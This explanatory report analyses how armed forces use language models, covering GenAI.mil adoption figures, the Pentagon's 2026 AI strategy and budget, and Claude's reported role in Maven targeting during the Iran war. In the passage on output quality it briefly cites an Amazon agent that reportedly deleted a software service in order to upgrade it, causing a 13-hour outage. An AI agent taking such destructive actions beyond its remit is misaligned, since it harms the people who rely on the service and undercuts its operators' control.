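# Administrative and Combat Uses of Language Models in Armed Forces, and What They Reveal About Military Power

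## What is the argument about?

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text, and often from images and computer code, and can answer questions, draft, summarise and carry out tasks. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Armed forces now buy access to such models from the companies that build them. The most visible buyer is the US Department of Defense, commonly known as the Pentagon and called the Department of War by the present administration. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its employees can use a government version of Gemini. The Pentagon later added ChatGPT and Grok to the site (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

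Leaders across the armed forces use language models for office work such as writing evaluations, awards, counselling statements and memos, as Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, describes in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), published by the London defence think tank RUSI, discusses press reports that Claude, a model of the same general kind, was used in the American strikes on Iran in 2026. It reportedly ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for fusing intelligence data and supporting targeting. Claude could also have written the evaluations, since nothing in its design ties it to either job.

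When the Pentagon signs a contract with Anthropic or Google, outsiders learn that it has bought a general tool, but much less about what the tool is for. The argument is over how much more they can infer from such ties, and in particular whether they can infer anything about who would win a war between great powers.

### Software that writes and software that sees

Developers build a language model by training a network of adjustable numbers to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in large amounts of text. Each wrong prediction changes the numbers slightly. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, and in use it produces its reply one token at a time. The same procedure can produce an award citation, a translation or a summary of forty intelligence reports. An agent is a language model with a goal and access to other software. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI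 tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) gives the examples of running a scheduled search and executing an email campaign.

Computer vision models label objects in images rather than generate text. Developers show a model many images in which people have marked the tanks, trucks and aircraft, and the model learns to label new images the same way. Its output is a category, a position and usually a confidence score. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses both kinds of model as parts of decision support systems, software that gathers data and offers assessments or options to a person who decides. According to the paper, vision models can recognise weapons, soldiers and tanks in live sensor feeds, while vendors advertise language models for briefings, draft reports and explanations.

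Palantir's MetaConstellation, one of the examples Wood and colleagues give, uses vision models to track vehicles and changes in terrain, and language software to search text for hostile actors and their locations. Users can query the whole system in plain English. They add that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny, so this account describes what the company offers and is not evidence of how well it works.

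The difference matters when reading the news, because a headline about AI finding a target may describe a system with no language model in it. The Pentagon began putting AI into its targeting work through Project Maven years before ChatGPT existed. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a language model that only summarizes what the vision software found, even though its summary affects which findings a commander reads. Many current language models also accept images, which makes the two kinds of system harder to tell apart.

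### Office work, support and combat

Administrative use covers the work of running the organisation, such as drafting, personnel files, budgets, contracts and reports to Congress. Operational support assists operations without choosing targets, and includes logistics, translation, intelligence summaries and planning. Combat use means finding, ranking or striking targets, assessing the results of strikes, or controlling weapons.

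Most of the dispute is about operational support. Hardly anyone thinks that writing award citations faster helps win battles, or denies that ranking targets is part of fighting. A summary of intercepted radio traffic is harder to classify, because the model does the same work whether the summary ends up in a weekly digest that goes unread or with a planner who may use it to choose targets.

The political scientist Henry Farrell wrote *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* (Programmable Mutter, 2026) during a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses of Claude. He thinks the important disagreement was about bureaucratic uses of AI in war, and that robot armies were a distraction. He reasons that troops and equipment achieve little unless an organisation gets them to roughly the right place at the right time, where they can reinforce one another. The Pentagon's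 bureaucracy exists to do this, however clumsily, so software that helps a large organisation manage information also helps it fight.

One of Farrell's examples is removing sensitive details about sources and methods from classified documents so that the documents can be shared with allies. This is clerical work, but doing it faster can let allies act on the information sooner. He does not estimate how large such gains are, however, and he expects the same systems to introduce a good deal of error.

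### How the Pentagon sorts its own projects

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The memorandum to the department's senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026) lists seven "pace-setting projects" under three mission areas. Each project has a single accountable leader who reports progress monthly, and its first demonstration was due within six months.

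| Mission area | Project | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms look for, test and scale new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-enabled simulation, to stay ahead of opponents who use AI |
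| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | A shorter path from technical intelligence to new capabilities, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years" |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Deterrence that moves from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Leading commercial models for three million civilian and military personnel, "at all classification levels" |
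| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying agents that change office workflows |

These headings reflect the Pentagon's organisation more than how close each project is to combat. Open Arsenal is listed under intelligence, although its product is weapons. GenAI.mil is listed under enterprise, but a model that runs at every classification level is available to analysts handling secret files as well as clerks processing leave forms. The number of projects under each heading is also a poor guide to how use is divided among them. Three of the seven projects are for warfighting, but a single enterprise project is meant to reach the entire workforce.

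Agent Network is the awkward case because it supports the kill chain, the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. When the Pentagon launched the project in June 2026, officials promised in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That assurance covers the final decision but leaves room for software to do much of the finding and listing beforehand, and finding targets is combat use even when a person approves each one.

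Some people doubt that agents can do this work. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argued in July 2025 that a language model performs a limited amount of computation per token and must therefore fail at tasks that need more. But a model can get around much of that limit by writing out intermediate steps or using other software for the calculation. Overseeing agents is a harder problem to solve. A Pentagon intelligence-security official told Washington Technology that many offices are now beginning to deploy agents, that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

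### Combat power, the military balance and signposts

Combat power is what a force can do to an opponent in battle and how long it can keep doing it. The phrase entered the US Army's main operations manual in 1939, without a definition, according to The Dupuy Institute's *The Origins Of The U.S. Army’s Concept Of Combat Power* (2018). The 1962 edition defined it as a combination of a commander's physical means and the moral strength of the command, "significant only in relation to the combat power of the opposing forces". In 1968 the Army added communications, the condition of equipment and the status of supply to its elements. The Army has therefore counted maintenance and supply as part of combat power for more than half a century, so a language model that improves them could in principle add to combat power.

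Observers tend to overlook the clause about opposing forces. A military balance is the combat power of one state relative to a rival's. If American and Chinese staffs both learn to plan in half the time, both forces have improved, but the balance may not have changed. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for 42 years, built this into his method. His description in *Surviving and shaping long term competitions* calls for a careful comparison of American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries, including logistics, training and even the effect of procurement practices on cost and lead times. Office software would fit into such a comparison, provided someone also assessed the rival's.

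Nobody can observe a future war, so analysts look for signposts, which are observable events chosen in advance because they should show which of several possible futures is arriving. A good signpost is likely in one future and unlikely in the others. One would expect an army to buy the same chatbots as every large employer in nearly any future, so that purchase is a weaker signpost than an army reorganising its headquarters around them.

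### Three readings

One reading is that this is ordinary office modernisation, and that GenAI.mil will do for the Pentagon roughly what the same products do for an insurance company. Burke comes closest to this view. He expects a "boring future" in which AI tools make good leaders better and lazy ones lazier. When he wrote, in January 2026, most businesses were seeing no return on their AI spending, and managers complained of having to correct poor machine-written work. But he writes about leadership and office culture, and his evidence that officers use chatbots for paperwork is a quick web search, so he offers little on classified systems or war. One of his examples also fits this reading poorly. Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, talked about using a chatbot for personal decisions, but he also mentioned predicting logistical shortfalls, which is operational support.

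Others treat language models as part of an enabling technology whose military effects are real but slow to arrive. Wood and colleagues argue for judging each system separately, quoting the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to "electricity, computers, or the internal combustion engine". The comparison does not address how quickly AI's effects will arrive. The political scientist Jon Lindsay makes the case for slowness in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He argues that commercial AI succeeds where data are plentiful and people agree on what counts as success, and that war tends to destroy both conditions.

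He works through eight conditions that favour machine learning, listed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, clear feedback, and a pattern that does not change quickly. Combat meets hardly any of them. It may become even less suitable for machine learning, because if AI speeds up war, the patterns that AI has learned will go out of date sooner.

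Military work that follows forms and procedures meets the conditions much better. Lindsay therefore expects applications to be more promising in logistics, administration, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. Even there, he thinks full automation will be difficult because staff work needs constant judgment. He also thinks the larger gains depend on changes in the surrounding organisation, much as the car needed roads and repair shops before it could replace the horse.

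One of the eight conditions is now dated because it rules out long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge, which language models have become far better at since 2023. His points about scarce wartime data and an enemy who adapts depend less on how capable the model is. The specialists in Breaking Defense's *What to expect from military AI in 2030* (2025) also expected the biggest advances in logistics, intelligence and decision-making. One of them, Joshua Wallin, warned that autonomous vehicles remain difficult, above all on the ground.

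The boldest reading, and the official one in Hegseth's strategy, is that a shift in combat power is already under way. He wrote that AI-enabled warfare will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", and he told the Pentagon to treat adoption rates as decisive variables in a race where "speed wins". He applies this to paperwork as well. In a message to the workforce that Joint Base San Antonio published, he listed writing documents, doing research and formatting content, and promised that "by mastering this tool, we will outpace our adversaries." But he is promoting a programme, and a forecast about the next decade is weak evidence about the present. His memorandum also concedes part of Lindsay's argument, since becoming "AI-first" requires the Pentagon to reinvent its workflows as if AI had existed when it first designed them, which is the slow part of adoption.

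Two essays from the National Defense University, a Pentagon school for senior officers and officials, offer a theory that supports the same view. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that AI systems increasingly determine which data count, which patterns get priority and which options reach a commander. Superiority then depends less on better sensors or faster weapons and more on controlling the setting in which people decide. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) applies this idea to opponents, arguing that a side that filters information well and commits early leaves its rival fewer responses and less time to choose among them. Power therefore comes increasingly from structuring choices and less from amassing force.

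If this is right, the distinction between office and battlefield uses matters much less, because a model that only arranges a commander's reading already influences how the force fights. Annett and Giordano, who speak for themselves and not for the university, support this position with reasoning alone and offer no battles or measurements as evidence. They also warn, contrary to the optimistic version of the argument, that heavier use of AI might leave a force weaker, because an enemy who corrupts the data or manipulates the models can do harm without firing a shot.

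The RUSI paper doesn't fit neatly into any of these camps. It accepts that the pace of the strikes on Iran was new for the US military and that AI seemingly made it possible. But it argues that attention to targeting hides what AI does in logistics, training, translation and cyber defence, because people group these uses with everyday productivity software and then neglect to ask how they shape operations. It points to the Defense Logistics Agency, which cites more than 200 use cases and 55 AI models at various stages of deployment.

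Those numbers show breadth, but not what share of the systems are language models, since software that forecasts demand or schedules maintenance is often an older kind of predictive model. The paper argues for keeping predictive and generative models separate. Its main concern is that commanders will give up deliberation for speed, and it leaves open whether that speed would change who wins.

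## Is most military use of language models administrative?

Most military use of language models is administrative if measured by the number of users. Far more American military employees use the models to draft and search documents than work on the platform that supports targeting. The balance looks different when measured by money, projects, or the harm a single mistake could do. The headcount is also weaker evidence than it seems, because office workers would make up most of the users even if language models were transforming combat.

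### Home-grown chatbots and their successor

The US military was using language models well before it opened GenAI.mil. The Air Force Research Laboratory built a chatbot called NIPRGPT, and many people asked it for presentation outlines and meeting summaries, one of the laboratory's computer scientists said in TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches*. "People are just trying to get time back," he said. Officials had worried that people would ask it how to make something destructive. By October 2024 the Army was testing its own tool, CamoGPT, with about 10,000 users. People across the services also used a third tool, Ask Sage.

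Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had a harder time. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, its staff had many more meetings to attend and summarise for people elsewhere, including the National Security Council. They tried generating summaries automatically from recordings, but readers disagreed about what was important and the summaries didn't help. In early 2024 the command put a language model on the Pentagon's secret network. It helped staff write code, decide which documents they could release, and find the right part of a long document.

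In summer 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On 9 December it launched GenAI.mil, a site offering a version of Google's Gemini. According to the launch announcement from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the site can handle controlled unclassified information, which the government keeps from the public but doesn't classify. Users can chat with the model, upload files, search the web and run longer research tasks. In June 2026 the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to the site.

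ChatGPT and Grok joined the Pentagon's generative AI portal at the end of August 2026. The Pentagon's release, quoted by Lopez, describes ChatGPT as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work" in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials had also planned to add Claude, but a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use ended that plan (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

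On the day GenAI.mil launched, Hegseth told all staff to log in, learn the tool and build it into their work immediately, adding that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", according to Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*. Posters went up around the Pentagon, and some employees mistook an invitation that popped up on their office computers for a hacking attempt or a security test. Within two months, every service under the Pentagon had made GenAI.mil its preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy made it mandatory, and the Air Force began retiring NIPRGPT. Only the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and has its own chatbot, had not made the change.

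When an employer orders three million people to open a website, a high visitor count shows that many of them obeyed, but only some of them will have found it useful.

### What staff do with it

About a week after GenAI.mil launched, service members and officials interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* mostly described using it for paperwork, such as award packages, emails, memos and performance reviews. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company, and a reservist used it to draft 60-day training plans. Some people used it to write orders, which is closer to operations.

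Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave similar examples. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, he mentioned job descriptions and the annual reports that Congress requires. He said he was talking about "the average employee" and not the fighting forces in Central Command.

In spring 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer, which builds agents to do tasks that people describe in ordinary language. The Department of War's announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*, suggests agents that write after-action reports, turn images into memos and analyse financial data. Google Cloud gives more modest examples, such as drafting notes to read before a meeting, listing action items from a call and preparing award submissions.

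Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, a Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The official also counted 1.1 million sessions (one person using one agent once), or about eleven per agent. Since a popular agent can have thousands of sessions a week, most of the others must have had very few. Use may also have dropped after the first burst of interest. The total works out to more than 220,000 sessions a week, but the official put the current average at about 180,000.

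Some of the most popular agents on GenAI.mil draft after-action reports and staff estimates. A staff estimate is a formal assessment of what an operation will require, so drafting one is operational support even though it looks like ordinary office work. Counting all GenAI.mil users as administrative therefore overstates administrative use, but no published breakdown shows by how much.

Knowing which unit uses the tool doesn't show whether the use is administrative either. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that a Pentagon task force is using GenAI.mil to streamline work in the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Both are combat formations, but an airborne division also has to process leave requests and order spare parts.

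### How good is the output?

Public evidence about quality comes from users and officials rather than scored tests, and the accounts from December 2025 are mixed. The corporal said the model covered points in his procedures that he hadn't considered, and his superiors praised the result. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the Army had received, if not the best. The reservist found his training plans acceptable, but they lacked the Army's doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop", meaning generic filler. Several people stressed that users have to check everything.

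The sharpest disagreement is about web search. When a user asks a question, GenAI.mil can retrieve related text and give it to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The launch announcement said that using Google Search ensures reliable answers and greatly reduces the risk of invented ones. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the feature was "catastrophic for accuracy" because it was on by default and mixed web content into work that needed verified sources.

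Both could be partly right. Retrieval gives the model source text to work from, so it is less likely to make things up, but the answer can only be as good as that text. For a question about current Army doctrine, retrieving a web page may produce a worse answer than retrieving nothing. The older military tools relied on collections of documents that users chose. GenAI.mil users could switch the web feature off, but the official said nobody had trained them to look for the setting.

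Training has improved since then but still reaches few people. The Pentagon offers free courses, and Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up and that there was a waiting list. That was about 3 percent of the 1.5 million users he claimed.

Official praise is hard to check. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, said he had asked a short-staffed team to write a report to Congress with GenAI.mil. He said the team told him it was their best report in five years. He didn't name the report, and the judgment came from the people who wrote it. Glassman also said there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. The comparison is fair for overall productivity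 but less convincing for accuracy, which an office could test by having experts grade reports without knowing which ones a model had drafted.

The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* uses "reliability" in a different sense. It says the platform has proven reliability and cites 100 percent uptime, which means the site was always available. Uptime doesn't measure whether the platform's answers were correct.

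The Pentagon did not reply when Rogelberg (2026) asked it to comment on its claims for *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. She cites a survey by the software firm WalkMe of workers in general, in which only 9 percent trusted AI with complex tasks. Agents add risk because they act as well as write. Sceptics quoted by Breaking Defense point to an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted a software service to upgrade it, causing a 13-hour outage. Pentagon officials answer that they have safeguards and a busy testing team, but they haven't said what the tests found.

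### What the user counts count

The commonly cited growth in GenAI.mil use, from 80,000 people in December 2025 to 1.7 million in September 2026, starts from a count of people who were using other tools. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said the 80,000 were using generative AI through "homebrew, bespoke models". Mazol dated the figure to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, whereas Michael dated it to December 2025. The 1,775 percent increase in the Fortune headline is the growth from 80,000 to 1.5 million, so it compares users of the old tools with users of the new one.

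GenAI.mil grew very quickly and then slowed. It had 1.1 million unique users by 2 February 2026, less than eight weeks after launch. Glassman gave 1.2 million in April, and the count was 1.3 million in May. In June, CDAO (2026) said that more than 1.6 million people had used it. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) followed on 2 July, and Mazol was still giving 1.7 million in late September. The count can only rise, because it includes everyone who has ever opened GenAI.mil, even someone who tried it once in December. The 1.7 million users equal about 57 percent of a workforce of three million.

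Figures for daily use conflict. In June Michael said that one and a half million people were "using AI every day", and *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) therefore reported 1.5 million daily users. But in September Mazol put the number who use it "pretty much every day" at about half a million. Unless daily use fell by two-thirds over the summer, Michael was probably describing everyone who had used the site.

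The number of prompts, the requests that users type, also suggests light use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports more than 57 million prompts and 1.3 million users, citing a LinkedIn post by the Pentagon's research and engineering office. That is about 44 prompts per user in a little over five months, or roughly two a week.

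Individual use varies widely around the average. Even if half a million heavy users had written all 57 million prompts, they would have averaged only about one per working day. But a single prompt can start a long research task or produce a summary of a hundred-page file, so the number of prompts may understate how much work the models do. Users had also uploaded 6.9 million documents, about five each.

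The post's count of 870,000 agent sessions is lower than the 1.1 million that a Pentagon official had already given in April, so the two counts must use different dates or definitions.

In September, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the figure came from a top Pentagon official. That same week, Mazol gave 1.7 million as the total number of people who had ever used the site. The figures conflict, because a week's users can't outnumber all users to date. Mazol may have been repeating the July total, in which case use could have jumped after ChatGPT and Grok arrived. The larger figure may also count something other than people, such as separate logins for each model. Until the Pentagon explains the difference, the safer estimate is that at least 1.7 million people have tried GenAI.mil and around half a million, a sixth of the workforce, rely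 on it most days.

### Four ways to measure the balance

The best available comparison is with the targeting platform Maven. Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

| Measure | Office side | Combat side | Which side looks larger |
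|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.7 million have used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | Just over 100,000 use Maven, up from about 50,000 in January | Office, by about 17 to 1 |
| Money | No separate public figure for GenAI.mil | $2.3 billion requested for Maven and the Joint Fires Network | Probably combat, though the language models' share is unknown |
| Projects | Two of the Pentagon's seven leading AI projects | Three for warfighting, and two more for intelligence | Combat |
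| Consequence of one use | Usually a better or worse document | Possibly a strike on the right or wrong target | Combat, by a margin nobody has measured |

Even the first row needs careful reading, because Maven is not a language model and many of its users may rarely use the one inside it. They also don't all work on targets, since the National Guard teaches people to use Maven for data ranging from the weather to the location of troops. Some people surely use both Maven and GenAI.mil. The trend is still informative, because Maven's user base doubled in about eight months while GenAI.mil's grew by roughly half.

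The count of projects says little about volume, but it does show where the Pentagon's leaders want new work to go.

Consequences are the hardest to measure and arguably matter most. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If a language model influenced even a small fraction of those strikes, the effects could outweigh those of millions of memos. But paperwork can also get people hurt. In December, service members wondered whether colleagues should use GenAI.mil for a rifle range's risk assessment or a weather analysis before a drone flight, and who would be to blame if a mistake went unnoticed.

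### What the budget buys

The largest figure in the news has little to do with language models. The Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The group had received $225.9 million the year before (DefenseScoop, 2026). It took over from Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones. A Pentagon budget official said the group works with companies to test different systems and the software that coordinates them (Breaking Defense, 2026).

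The Pentagon's own documents support this reading. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* includes $20.6 billion to counter drones and other uncrewed systems. Adding the $54.6 billion gives $75.2 billion, which matches the $75 billion for drones and counter-drone technology in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The official slides, the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request*, list "over $74B" for the same purpose. The $54.6 billion is therefore for drones. Some of it will pay for AI, but mainly AI that steers and coordinates vehicles.

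AI and command software have a separate request of $58.5 billion, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It has three main parts:

- $46 billion over several years for an "AI arsenal" of computing infrastructure
- $6.8 billion to put AI into platforms, systems and workflows, for military and business activities alike
- $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which connects battlefield intelligence to weapons

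None of these lines covers language models alone, since a data centre can also run an image classifier or a simulation of a new missile. But the officials who argue for the AI arsenal mostly talk about classified work. Mazol says the Pentagon can't train a model on secret data in a commercial data centre, and he wants computing power close to likely war zones and in containers that troops can take with them. Michael says secret and top-secret work needs a cloud cut off from other networks. DefenseScoop puts the request for the arsenal at close to $30 billion for 2027 alone, which may be the first instalment of the $46 billion. If the money goes where Mazol and Michael say, most of it will support uses that today's unclassified GenAI.mil doesn't cover.

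It is unclear whether the $2.3 billion for Maven covers one year or five. Greenberg Traurig lists it as part of the 2027 request, but ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* says that it covers five years and that the previous plan had nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Spread evenly over five years, it would be about $460 million a year. DefenseScoop (2026) found more than $2 billion in the 2027 budget materials for command software licences and engineering support, including over $1.5 billion for access to Maven. That is hard to reconcile with a five-year total of $2.3 billion unless the money comes from different budget lines.

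The nearest figure for administrative use is the combined $800 million ceiling on the four contracts from 2025. It is a poor match because a ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and the contracts cover many kinds of AI projects. Maven is clearly the larger purchase on the one-year reading, but the comparison is too close to call on the five-year reading.

Citing the full request as spending on AI warfare also counts money that Congress may never provide. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) divides the defence budget request into $1.1 trillion of ordinary annual funding and $350 billion of mandatory funding, which depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill, known as reconciliation. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion of the mandatory funding under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy".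 The funding for the AI arsenal is also mandatory. The House Appropriations Committee included $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group in the annual defence bill.

### Most users would be office workers anyway

A modern military needs far more people to supply, repair, pay, treat and house its forces than to choose targets. GenAI.mil is open to all of them, including civilians and contractors. Many of those who don't use it also have non-combat jobs. Glassman doubts that everyone will ever use it, because the workforce includes many mechanics and other people "turning wrenches".

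This base rate limits what anyone can infer from the 17-to-1 ratio. Even if language models had already transformed targeting and all 100,000 Maven users relied on one all day, those users would make up less than 6 percent of the combined users of Maven and GenAI.mil. If the models were useless for targeting and nobody used them for it, the combat share would be zero. Office users would be an overwhelming majority in both cases. If the number of Maven users tripled, they would still be only 15 percent of the total.

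The share of office workers among users has very little diagnosticity, the analysts' term for how much more likely an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Better measures would be the proportion of targeting and planning staffs that use a language model, the steps they use it for, and how often they act on its output without redoing the work.

Staff shortages also increase office use. Glassman said that the Pentagon had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation programme, and that the war with Iran had given those who remained more work. A team that has lost half its writers will use a drafting tool whether or not AI is useful in battle.

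### What the public doesn't see

Uneven publicity further distorts the evidence. The Pentagon promotes GenAI.mil with posters, press releases and LinkedIn posts, and its officials announce new user totals at conferences. It publishes no comparable series for language models on its secret and top-secret networks. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from the special operations association SOAA, reports that the user count accompanying a spring 2026 Pentagon announcement about classified AI was GenAI.mil's 1.3 million. DefenseScoop found the Pentagon unforthcoming even about how people use the unclassified tool.

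The missing part could be important because operational headquarters do much of their work on classified networks. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that her team did almost nothing on the unclassified network. The team had been using a language model since early that year, but a survey of GenAI.mil would have missed nearly all of the team's work. The gap may soon widen, because Hegseth's strategy promised commercial models at every classification level, and Mazol said in September 2026 that the Pentagon would extend them to the secret and top-secret networks and to its most restricted programmes.

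Some information about combat is public despite the secrecy. Officials advertise Maven's successes, and Stanley called the result "magic on the battlefield". But they present the platform as a whole, so the public hears how many targets American forces struck and very little about what the language model contributed. Classified work is also not necessarily combat work. The uses Moore described on the secret network were writing code, reviewing documents for release and finding the right passage in a long text, much the same jobs people do on the unclassified network.

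## What have language models done in combat operations?

In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American staff used Anthropic's Claude, a language model running inside Maven, to query their intelligence data, and probably to help draw up and rank lists of targets. It is uncertain how much of the work Claude did, partly because Maven could find targets and match weapons to them before Claude was added. American forces also reportedly used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but there is much more evidence about its use in the Iran war.

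### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. Palantir's platform does far more than sort video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Staff used to collect information from systems that didn't work together, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said this took 97 percent of their time and left 3 percent for analysis. His estimate sounds more like an impression than a measurement, but the time spent collecting information explains why Maven puts everything on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources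 in 2024.

Maven's computer vision models mark each possible target with a yellow box on the user's screen for a person to check. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. The vision models have probably improved since then, and the figures don't measure anything Claude does.

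Other software combines these detections with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. When a user picks a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program, and none of these steps requires a language model.

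The language model layer came last. Palantir provides it through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, and announced in November 2024 that it would use the platform to bring Claude to classified networks. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, work with documents they upload, and build assistants that have access to military data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision software. For example, a vision model might label a truck in each of forty images, and a language model could then detect that the trucks always arrive on the same day. Batir said the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. The layer also handles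 some of the clerical work that Farrell described, such as providing a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

On 9 March 2026, ten days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, a formally approved programme with a lasting place in the budget. Harper reports a deadline of September, the end of the fiscal year. Feinberg also moved oversight of the platform to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had shared responsibility for Maven with the geospatial agency since 2022. The order shows that Pentagon leaders wanted to keep Maven, but it came too early to be based on a full study of how Maven performed in Iran.

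### From a commander's request to an order

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Central Command's targeting process in six steps, drawing on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist.

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. Maven's vision models flag objects, and the platform checks classified records against open sources such as social media.
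3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets with the available munitions. Maven recommends weapons, taking account of stockpiles and of how each weapon has performed against similar targets, according to a Guardian report summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of different strikes would be. The Guardian also reported that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.
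5. Planners turn the database into a war plan. Maven can generate courses of action that include the direction of attack and the munitions, as Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March.
6. Operations staff write the air tasking orders, which tell units what to fly and when.

After a strike, Maven helps staff assess the damage, and that assessment informs the next target list. Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target.

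Maven helps most clearly with finding targets and choosing weapons, and least with the final step. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the air tasking cycle, in which planners must match each target to a weapon, each weapon to an aircraft, and each aircraft to a crew, refuelling tankers, escorts and radio frequencies. American doctrine allows 72 hours for this, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War and that an Air Force manual repeated in 2024. Staff have done much of the work on target lists in Excel and PowerPoint, and they struggle to keep versions consistent across headquarters.

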